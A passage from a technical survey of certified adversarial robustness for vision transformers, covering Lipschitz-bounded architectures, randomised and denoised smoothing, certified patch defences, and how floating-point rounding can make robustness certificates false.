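ViT-T/16 and DeiT-T are the smallest of the 14 ImageNet models that Gupta and Verma tested, and the other 12 have a certified accuracy of zero. The next best, ViT-S/16, has a bound of 72.9, so at this radius the correct class would have to lead by 14.6. Depth affects the bound more than anything else. The ten models with 12 layers have bounds between 11 and 8,800, while the four with 24 layers have bounds between 270 million and 41 billion. Three of those four are Swin models, which limit attention to windows of 49 tokens, but this doesn't compensate for the extra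 layers.

The bound itself may also be wrong. Gupta and Verma state the constants they use for linear layers, convolutions, GELU and L2 attention, but they don't mention layer normalisation. Standard vision transformers contain it, and with the small constant usually added to the variance, one layer can stretch distances by a factor of up to 1,000. If the calculation leaves it out, the bounds are too low and the certificates are not sound.

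### LipShiFT: shifting features instead of attending

Menon and colleagues avoid the problem of attention by replacing it with a shift. Their network, LipShiFT, still divides the image into patches, and the shift moves part of each patch's features to neighbouring patches. The shift has no learned weights and never increases the distance between two inputs, whatever the number of patches. Information spreads across the image as the features pass through more layers.

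They also change most of the remaining parts. CenterNorm replaces the original normalisation, and MaxMin, an activation with a Lipschitz constant of 1, replaces GELU. A single linear map that includes its own residual connection replaces the feed-forward block, so the bound can account for cancellation between the map and the residual connection. The training loss uses the current Lipschitz bound to push the margin high enough for a certificate at the target radius.

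All the tests used an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Some of the networks also trained on five million artificial images from a diffusion model:

| Dataset | Artificial images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Reported certified accuracy | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 71.8% | 65.0% | 63.2% | 192 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 73.6% | 66.5% | 65.2% | 427 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 43.3% | 37.0% | 34.1% | 48 |
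| CIFAR-100 | yes | 44.5% | 37.8% | 35.8% | 69 |
| Tiny ImageNet | no | 36.2% | 32.1% | 28.1% | 27 |

LipShiFT's reported certified accuracy is 1.3 to 4 percentage points below its accuracy under AutoAttack, a much smaller gap than CertViT's. LipShiFT has higher Lipschitz bounds than CertViT, but it also has larger margins. A Lipschitz constant means little without the margin, because doubling all class scores doubles both.

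These certificates are doubtful because Menon and colleagues multiply the Lipschitz bound by one minus the rate of dropout, the random removal of features during training. In PyTorch, which they used, dropout does nothing at test time, so the network's true constant doesn't shrink. The stated bound would be 10% too low at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 60% too low at 0.6. In their comparison of dropout rates, 0.6 gave the lowest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this scaling. The reported certified accuracies may therefore be too high.

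Menon and colleagues present LipShiFT as stronger than CertViT, and on CIFAR-10 it certifies about twice as many images. On Tiny ImageNet, LipShiFT is the larger model, with 49 million parameters to CertViT's roughly 9 million. Menon and colleagues describe it as nearly half CertViT's size, but their table lists CertViT's networks at ten times their actual size.

LipShiFT's results provide little evidence about attention. A shift moves the same features to the same places for every image, whereas the way attention mixes the patches depends on the image. This dependence makes attention hard to bound. The results do suggest that a network can keep the patches and layered structure of a vision transformer and still have a small enough Lipschitz constant.

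*LipNeXt* (2026) applies a similar approach to networks with more than a billion parameters. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, each of its mixing layers applies an orthogonal matrix, shifts the features and then applies the matrix's inverse, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. LipNeXt improved on the best previous clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet. It leaves out attention because there is no straightforward way to control attention's Lipschitz constant.

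### How far transformers trail convolutional networks

*Lipschitz Thinking* reports that no transformer is known to have been certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional models. It concludes that Lipschitz transformers are better suited to stable training than to certification. Its discussion of attention doesn't mention CertViT, which used the standard radius of 36/255. If CertViT's bounds are valid, the statement about radii is too strong as written.

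Transformers still have much lower certified accuracy than convolutional networks. At this radius, CertViT certifies 33.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 2.3% of Tiny ImageNet images, compared with 78.1% and 37.0% for the best convolutional network in Menon and colleagues' comparison. The evidence is even weaker for dot-product attention, since LoFAST's three-layer network had a certified accuracy of only 3.0% on CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius of 0.1. LipShiFT comes closest to the convolutional results, but it has no attention.

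### Attention with a constant of 1

Other work has tried to give attention itself a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes all the linear maps in attention orthogonal and bounds the effect of the softmax. It reports better deterministic certificates than earlier methods for transformers, but only on language tasks.

A newer approach treats attention as a step of gradient descent. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, update a query token x, given the context tokens y_1 to y_N, to

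x − η · Σ_j a_j·A·y_j,

where the weights a_j are the softmax of the scores ⟨x, A·y_j⟩. The same matrix A produces the scores and the values, and the block subtracts its output instead of adding it. The sum is the gradient of log Σ exp⟨x, A·y_j⟩, which is a convex function of x. The derivative of the update is therefore the identity matrix minus η times the covariance of the vectors A·y_j under the attention weights.

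In ordinary attention, this covariance makes the derivative grow without limit. Here the update subtracts it, scaled by the step size η to limit its effect. If R is the length of the longest vector A·y_j, any η up to 2/R² keeps every eigenvalue of the derivative between −1 and 1. For the context 0, 10 and −10 with A = 1, the largest allowed η is 0.02. At x = 0 the variance is 66.7, so the derivative is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7, or about −0.33.

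The constant of 1 holds for any number of tokens, but only if the context stays fixed. A perturbed image changes all the patches, including the context. Furuya and colleagues prove that the update has a finite constant with respect to the context, but this constant depends on the range of the tokens and, in a deep network, on the number of layers. They also cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, which builds its attention layer from a related construction.

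### What Lipschitz transformers can represent

Furuya and colleagues prove that, in one setting, a bounded constant doesn't prevent a transformer from representing the functions it needs. They consider functions that output a single number and have a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to the query and C with respect to the context. The distance between two contexts is the average distance the tokens must move to turn one context into the other. On any closed, bounded set of tokens, transformers made of the layers above can approximate every such function as closely as desired without exceeding either constant.

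The proof first constructs simple networks that take chosen values at any two inputs, as long as those values satisfy the bounds set by the constants. It then combines these networks by taking maxima and minima, which the architecture can compute. Vectors have no natural maximum or minimum, so the argument covers networks with a single output, such as the margin between two classes, but not networks with several outputs, such as a full set of ten class scores.

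The theorem gives no upper bound on the network size needed, and it doesn't show that training would find suitable weights. Furuya and colleagues acknowledge that it also leaves two practical obstacles to certification. The allowed step size in each layer depends on the range of tokens that reach it, which is hard to estimate precisely, and the length R of the longest vector is hard to certify. They propose looking for attention layers whose constants are easier to bound but which can still represent the same functions.

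## Certificates from random noise and from masking

Replacing attention makes a transformer easier to bound, but another approach leaves the network unchanged. The network classifies many altered copies of an image, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction. A small perturbation can shift only a limited share of the votes, so a large enough lead certifies the prediction. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so the network can be a vision transformer of ordinary size. However, the certificate covers only the voting classifier, not the transformer on its own.

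### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and runs a base network on the result. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base network chooses most often over all possible noise. Write pA for the probability of that class and pB for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

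R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof starts with the set of all inputs that the base network assigns to one class. The original image plus noise lands in this set with probability p. A perturbation δ shifts the whole noise distribution, and the proof must bound how far p can fall. Since the theorem assumes nothing about the network, the bound has to hold for every possible set.

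The set that loses the most probability consists of the points where the moved cloud is thinnest relative to the original one. The ratio of the two densities depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ. The worst set is therefore a half-space, with a flat boundary at a right angle to δ, and its probability falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can at worst lower the leading class from 0.9 to 0.75 and raise the runner-up from 0.1 to 0.25. At a length of 0.64 both could reach 0.5, so the guarantee covers only shorter perturbations.

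The formula also means that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This bound holds for any network because p is an average over noise, even though dot-product attention itself has no global Lipschitz constant.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no method can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier has the same two probabilities at the original image but a different majority class at the perturbed one. A particular network may still be robust beyond that radius, but proving it would take more information than these two probabilities.

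### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify a fresh set of copies, typically 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often that class appears.
3. Compute from the count a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this bound is above ½, return σ·Φ⁻¹(bound) as the certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

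The last step assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up has all the remaining probability. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies agree at σ = 0.5, the lower bound on pA is about 0.89 and the certified radius is 0.61, instead of the 0.64 that the observed 90% would give.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on pA is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the ceiling is 3.2σ, and with a million only about 4.35σ. The ceiling applies even to a network that returns the same class for every input, even though its true radius is infinite. Certifying robustness to large perturbations therefore requires strong noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

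The confidence level refers to the noise drawn for one image, so the procedure returns too large a radius in at most one run in 1,000. *LipNeXt* argues that even this rate rules out security-critical uses that need an absolute guarantee, and that lowering it would take far more noisy copies. No number of copies makes the guarantee absolute, but the second claim seems overstated. An error rate of one in a million needs only twice as many copies to keep the same ceiling on the radius, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy depends little on the confidence level.

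A deployed classifier also has to estimate the vote, although it needs fewer copies to pick a class than to certify a radius. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues made predictions from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds per image, and the procedure abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. The certificate guarantees that the majority class stays the same within the certified radius, but an attacker may still be able to cause an abstention by using a perturbation just inside that radius to bring the vote close to even.

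### What an ℓ2 radius means for a whole image

An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If every value changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance is √150,528 ≈ 388 times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/388, about 0.33/255, or a third of one brightness step. Image files store whole steps, so no other stored image lies within that ℓ∞ radius.

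The ball still contains many other images. Within a radius of 0.5, one colour value can change by 127 steps, or about 16,000 values can change by one step each. Covering a one-step change in every value requires a radius of at least 1.52.

No conversion can certify a larger box, because its corners would lie outside the ℓ2 ball, and Cohen and colleagues' second theorem shows that the probabilities pA and pB never support a guarantee there. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes.

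The loss is smaller for small images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.15/255.

### Denoise, then classify

Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194 on an ImageNet image, nearly 400 times a certified radius of 0.5. Networks trained on clean images fail on images this noisy. Cohen and colleagues instead trained a convolutional network on noisy images and reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, with 67% accuracy on unperturbed images. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds.

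*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a trained denoiser in front of a fixed, pretrained classifier. The radius formula holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier combined. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%, because the denoisers were not good enough.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise. During training, a diffusion model sees mixtures of the form

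√α·x + √(1 − α)·noise,

where α falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a series of timesteps. To remove noise of strength σ, Carlini and colleagues choose the timestep at which (1 − α)/α equals σ² and multiply the noisy image by √α. Their diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles the noise, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale corresponds to α = ½.

Image generation normally takes hundreds of denoising steps, but Carlini and colleagues use only one, which saves time and gives the classifier more accurate images. They suggest that a single step already uses all the information about the original image, and that each further step adds new noise, which can only destroy some of that information.

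Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT-large, a vision transformer classifier with 305 million. Without further training, the combination reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% on ImageNet at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the best earlier result. For comparison, the best transformer with a bounded Lipschitz constant reached 21.7% at radius 0.14. At radius 3.0, however, the combination's certified accuracy was only 13.1%, lower than that of several networks trained directly on noisy images.

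### Training on denoised images

In later work, researchers mostly try to reduce the damage from denoising. With a single denoising step, the error in the denoised image equals σ times the error in the estimated noise, so it tends to grow with the noise level. The denoised image may also show a different object, an error known as hallucination.

*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains the classifier on denoised images only if it still assigns them to the correct class. It also trains the classifier on adversarially altered versions of these images, but only if the classifier recognises every denoised copy of the original. In a test on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, dropping this last condition reduced accuracy without perturbation from 48.1% to 11.2%. On ImageNet, the method updates 0.9 million parameters, about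 1% of a ViT-B/16 classifier.

In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) train the classifier on deliberately hard images, which they create by adjusting the added noise so that the denoised image misleads the classifier as much as possible. The two groups used different classifiers and test images, so their results don't show whether it is better to avoid hard images or to train on them.

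In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) drop the separate denoiser. They first train a vision transformer to produce similar representations for the same image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to classify noisy images directly in one pass.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii, all with 99.9% confidence:

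| Method | Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Noisy copies | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | BEiT-large | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Jang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | One-pass transformer | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 100,000 | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | BEiT-v2 base | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 10,000 | 100 |

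Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures, including 29% at radius 3.0, but they tested only 100 images. Their 74% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so their lead over Jang and colleagues at radii 0.5 and 2.0 could easily be chance. Their training also beat Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuning method by 1 to 7 points at every radius under the same settings, which is a better sign of progress.

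The ℓ2 radius of 1.5 in the table guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 0.99/255, so smoothed transformers can certify roughly half of ImageNet pictures against a change of almost one brightness step in every colour value. On CIFAR-10, Jang and colleagues certified 80.3% of the full test set at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, which covers the ℓ∞ box of 1/255. The small vision transformers in the verification competition classify a smaller share of images correctly even without a perturbation, but their certificates are deterministic and hold for the transformer itself.

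### What a certificate costs

Lei and colleagues measured certification times on one graphics processor. Carlini and colleagues' method, with a smaller classifier than the original, took 3 minutes and 52 seconds per ImageNet picture for 10,000 noisy copies. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 validation pictures would take 134 days, which explains why most papers test 1,000 or fewer. Jang and Hedayatnia's groups use the same denoiser and classifiers of similar size, so their methods should take about as long. A method with several denoising steps and a majority vote for each noisy copy took 52 minutes per picture.

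Lei and colleagues' largest network took 1 minute and 41 seconds for 100,000 copies. A smaller version took 6 seconds for 10,000 copies and reached a certified accuracy of 62.6% at radius 0.5 and 27.0% at radius 2.0. They report better certified accuracy than Carlini and colleagues at every radius, but they compare against their own rerun of that method with the smaller classifier, which reached 61.0% at radius 0.5, while the original reached 71.1%. Even their largest network has lower certified accuracy than the original at radii 0.5 and 1.0, and higher from 1.5.

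Work from 2026 has tried to reduce the computation further. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network near the image, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method 9 to 12 times as fast as the best diffusion-based methods on ImageNet, though with lower certified accuracy.

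### One noise level for every image

Each figure in the ImageNet table comes from the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. Carlini and colleagues' classifier with 71.1% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is 82.8% accurate on unperturbed images. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, it can certify a radius of at most 0.8, so it certifies nothing at radius 1.0. Their classifier for radius 2.0 uses stronger noise and is only 60.0% accurate on unperturbed images.

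Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. The usual proof compares two noise distributions of the same width, so it may not apply if a perturbation changes the chosen level. They show that the usual radius remains valid as long as the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. To guarantee this, they train a second smoothed classifier that predicts the noise level, and certify its prediction too. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their error probabilities add up. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a computer proof checker.

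On CIFAR-10, choosing the noise level increased the time per image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds. These are the results on ImageNet:

| Noise level | No perturbation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 for all images | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 for all images | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

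The adaptive method gives one classifier with useful certificates at every radius. But on ImageNet, a fixed σ = 0.5 did slightly better up to radius 1.5, without fine-tuning, so the adaptive method helps only at larger radii.

### Votes from masked copies

An ℓ2 certificate offers little protection against an adversarial patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, which can completely change a small part of the image. A square of 32 × 32 pixels covers 2% of a 224 × 224 image, and changing every pixel in it from black to white moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of 55. For a patch of this size, the perturbation region contains every image that differs from the original only inside one such square, at any position.

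Voting also works here with masks instead of noise. Each copy of the image shows one narrow vertical strip and masks the rest. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 strips, one starting at each column, and those that run past the right edge continue on the left. The base network classifies every copy, and the class with the most votes wins. Levine and Feizi introduced this scheme in 2020 as derandomised smoothing. The certificate is deterministic because the classifier counts the votes from every copy instead of drawing a sample.

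If the strips are b pixels wide and the adversarial patch is m pixels wide, the patch can touch at most

Δ = m + b − 1

strips. The other copies look exactly as before, and so do their votes. At worst, each touched copy switches from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe if the lead is greater than 2Δ.

With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 50, so the lead must exceed 100 votes. If the correct class gets 170 votes, the runner-up 40 and other classes 14, the lead is 130 and the prediction is certified. Even if the patch switches 50 votes from the correct class to the runner-up, the correct class still wins by 120 to 90. If the top two classes instead get 155 and 60 votes, the lead is only 95. Switching 50 votes could then change the result to 105 to 110, so the prediction is not certified.

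The first image's lead of 130 also protects it against larger patches, up to 46 pixels wide (4.2% of the image).

### Why transformers suit masked images

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) used vision transformers as the base network. A convolutional network has to process the hidden pixels along with the visible ones, and it combines distant parts of the image only after many layers. A transformer can drop every token that is completely hidden. The remaining tokens keep their position vectors, which encode where they belong in the image, and attention can connect any two of them in the first layer.

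A full image has 196 tokens of 16 × 16 pixels, while a strip 19 pixels wide touches only 28 or 42. The computation in the feed-forward blocks falls in proportion to the number of tokens, and the computation of attention scores falls with the square of that number. Dropping the hidden tokens hardly changed accuracy.

Salman and colleagues trained all networks on strips of 19 pixels and compared transformers with convolutional networks of similar size on ImageNet. The patch sizes are shares of the image area, and the times are for 1,024 images:

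| Base network | Strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 22.8% | 18.3% | 15.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 14.0 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 61.4% | 33.3% | 28.1% | 24.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 43.8% | 38.3% | 34.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 58.7 |

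The voting procedure is the same in the first four rows, so the higher certified accuracy comes from the transformers classifying strips more accurately. Wider strips show the network more of the image, but the patch touches more of them. Widening the strips to 37 pixels raises Δ from 50 to 68 for a 2% patch. The two effects nearly cancel in certified accuracy, while clean accuracy rises by 4 points. An ordinary ViT-B without voting is 81.8% accurate and takes about a second for the same 1,024 images. Using only every tenth strip reduces the smoothed ViT-B's time to 3.2 seconds, with 36.9% certified accuracy for a 2% patch.

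On CIFAR-10, the smoothed ViT-B has a clean accuracy of 90.8%. It certifies 78.1% of images against 2 × 2 pixel patches and 67.6% against 4 × 4 patches.

### Covering the patch instead of outvoting it

A narrow strip hides most of the image, which makes classification hard. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced in 2022, hides as little as possible. It uses a set of masks such that at least one of them completely covers the adversarial patch, wherever the patch is. An incoming image goes through two rounds:

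1. Classify the image under each mask. If all predictions agree, return that class.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If all of these predictions agree with the dissenting one, return the dissenting class.
3. If no dissenting prediction passes this test, return the majority class.

The clean image is certified if the network classifies it correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask on its own. Under the mask that covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image, so the network classifies it correctly and still does when a second mask is added. If all first-round predictions agree, they must therefore be correct. If they disagree, a wrong minority prediction fails the second round, because adding the covering mask gives the correct class. If the covering mask produces the minority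 prediction, that prediction passes.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser reached a clean accuracy of 83.9% on ImageNet and a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. This certified accuracy is 24 points higher than that of the smoothed ViT-B at the same patch size. *MRCert* (2026) lists PatchCleanser among the defences for which a vision transformer is the strongest base network. The masks must be large enough for the expected patch, because the guarantee holds only if a mask fully covers the patch. The strip method uses the patch size only to compute the certificate.

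The network also has to classify images correctly with two masks applied at once. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on traffic signs with two convolutional networks and a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, certified accuracy was 1.7% and 4.8%. Training on masked images raised it to 53.5% and 60.0% but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 and 2.4 points. Each image took 666 runs of the network, one for each of the 36 masks alone and one for each pair of masks.

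More recent methods modify both approaches. *MRCert* describes PatchCURE as a masking defence that splits a vision transformer at an adjustable layer to trade computing time against robustness. It groups CrossCert and ViP with the smoothed vision transformers because they also rely on votes from partial images. *CertMask* (2025) addresses how to choose the masks and compares its method mainly with PatchCleanser, on networks including ViT-B/16.

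Some defences can certify more images because they give a weaker guarantee. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies certified detection, in which the system has to raise an alarm when a patch changes the prediction but need not recover the correct class. With a 2% patch on ImageNet, its method certified almost all the images that the network classified correctly. A person or another system has to decide what to do after an alarm, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt the system can trigger alarms.

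## What the proofs assume about arithmetic and software

Nearly all the certificates covered so far, including those from smoothing, are theorems about real numbers. The smoothing certificates also carry a stated statistical error. A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation, so the network that runs differs slightly from the network in the theorem. The verifier usually rounds too, and it may contain bugs.

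### How rounding reverses a margin

Networks commonly run in float32, which stores numbers to 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits. Float16 has 11 significant bits, or about three decimal digits, so neighbouring float16 numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.00098 apart.

Suppose the score of the correct class is 1 + 0.0004 + 0.0004, the rival's score is 0.0004 + 0.0003 + 1, and the computer adds from left to right. The exact scores are 1.0008 and 1.0007, so the margin is 0.0001. In float16, 1.0004 is closer to 1 than to the next float16 number, so the first addition for the correct class returns 1, and so does the second. The rival's two small terms first add up to about 0.0007, and adding 1 gives 1.0007, which rounds up to 1.00098. The computed margin is about −0.001, and the network predicts the wrong class.

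Float32 gets the sign right here, but it can get the sign wrong when the margin is several thousand times smaller. The result also depends on the order of the additions, which varies between software libraries and processors. If the computer added the small terms of the correct class first, both scores would round to 1.00098 and the classes would tie.

### Certified inputs that the network misclassifies

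Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, efficiently found inputs for which a complete verifier's robustness claims were false. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results. A complete verifier is easy to exploit because it certifies inputs even when the true minimum margin is barely above zero.

A looser method leaves a gap between its bound and the true minimum that might be large enough to absorb the rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that uses a global Lipschitz constant. The certifier calculates in exact fractions, and its developers proved its code correct with a proof checker, so only rounding in the network could make its certificates false.

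The networks had 8 to 12 hidden layers and no attention. Murray took test images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, moved them almost to the decision boundary and looked for certified points with a differently classified input inside the certified ℓ2 ball. The search found such points for all three networks and all three number formats:

| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
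| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 0.0004 to 0.009 |

The float32 radii are far too small to matter for images. The largest float16 radius is almost half of 0.02, the smallest radius in the LoFAST experiments on transformers.

Murray then used unmodified test images and ordinary radii, between 0.141 and 0.3. In float32, an attack restricted to whole brightness steps found no false certificate. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most certified images clear the certification threshold by more than those errors.

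Someone who controls the weights can remove that room. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But near a million, neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases much of the information the output layer needs to separate the classes.

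Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the certificate was false, because the attack found a differently classified image within the certified radius. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images. These counts are minimums, since the attack may have missed other false certificates.

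The computing environment can also trigger a backdoor. According to Murray, *No Soundness in the Real World* plants backdoors that activate under a particular order of additions or a particular numerical precision.

### A margin check that allows for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant can't solve the problem. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount between two inputs that are arbitrarily close, so a network in floating point has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network, where L bounds how fast the lead over one rival can change, and subtracts the rounding separately. The prediction is safe if, for every rival,

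computed lead − L·ε − E₀ − E₁ > 0.

E₀ bounds the effect of rounding on the lead at the original image, and E₁ bounds it at every image in the region. The exact lead at the original image is therefore at least the computed lead minus E₀. Moving to another image in the region lowers the exact lead by at most L·ε, and rounding can put the computed lead there at most E₁ below the exact lead. If the computed lead at the original image is 2, L·ε = 1.5, E₀ = 0.1 and E₁ = 0.2, the computed lead is at least 0.2 throughout the region, so the image is certified.

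The error bounds build up layer by layer. Each layer stretches the incoming error by roughly its largest singular value and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. For a sum of n products, the new error also contains the factor

(1 + u)ⁿ − 1,

where u is the largest relative error of one operation. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this factor is 0.00018 in float32 and 3.5 in float16. In float16 the possible error is therefore larger than the sum itself, and the corrected check certified nothing in that format on any network. This may be too pessimistic for accelerators that multiply in float16 but add in float32, which Murray's bounds do not yet model.

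In float32 the check rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches and certified nothing on the three altered networks. The table shows what it costs on ordinary networks, as certified accuracy:

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Exact arithmetic assumed | Float32, worst-case errors | Float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
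| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For the last column, Murray also ran the network in float64, measured the float32 error at each test image, and used these measurements to tighten both error bounds. The EMNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture, so network size doesn't explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the allowance L·ε grows with the radius. The input vector's length is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for EMNIST.

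Verifiers that relax one operation at a time may lose much more certified accuracy. One of them, ERAN, can account for floating-point rounding in DeepPoly, the method on which the text-recognition verifier STR-Cert builds. When ERAN used a float32 rounding allowance that Murray had deliberately made too lenient, its certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. ERAN adds an allowance to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers. In float64, neither tool lost any certificates.

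None of these networks was a transformer. Murray's theorem requires activations that can be computed without rounding, such as ReLU, and doesn't yet cover residual connections. A version for transformers would also need error terms for the exponentials, the divisions and the products of two computed values. Attention has no global Lipschitz constant, but this is less of an obstacle because the theorem also works with a constant that holds only inside the perturbation region.

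### Rounding inside the verifier

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that rounding in the verifier's arithmetic can push a computed certified radius above its true value. They found an adversarial example inside the certified radius of an unaltered test image. To fix this, they use interval arithmetic with outward rounding, which stores each number as an interval and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. In the float16 example, the correct score becomes [1, 1.00195] and the rival's becomes [1, 1.00098]. The lower bound on the lead is then −0.00098, so the case stays undecided.

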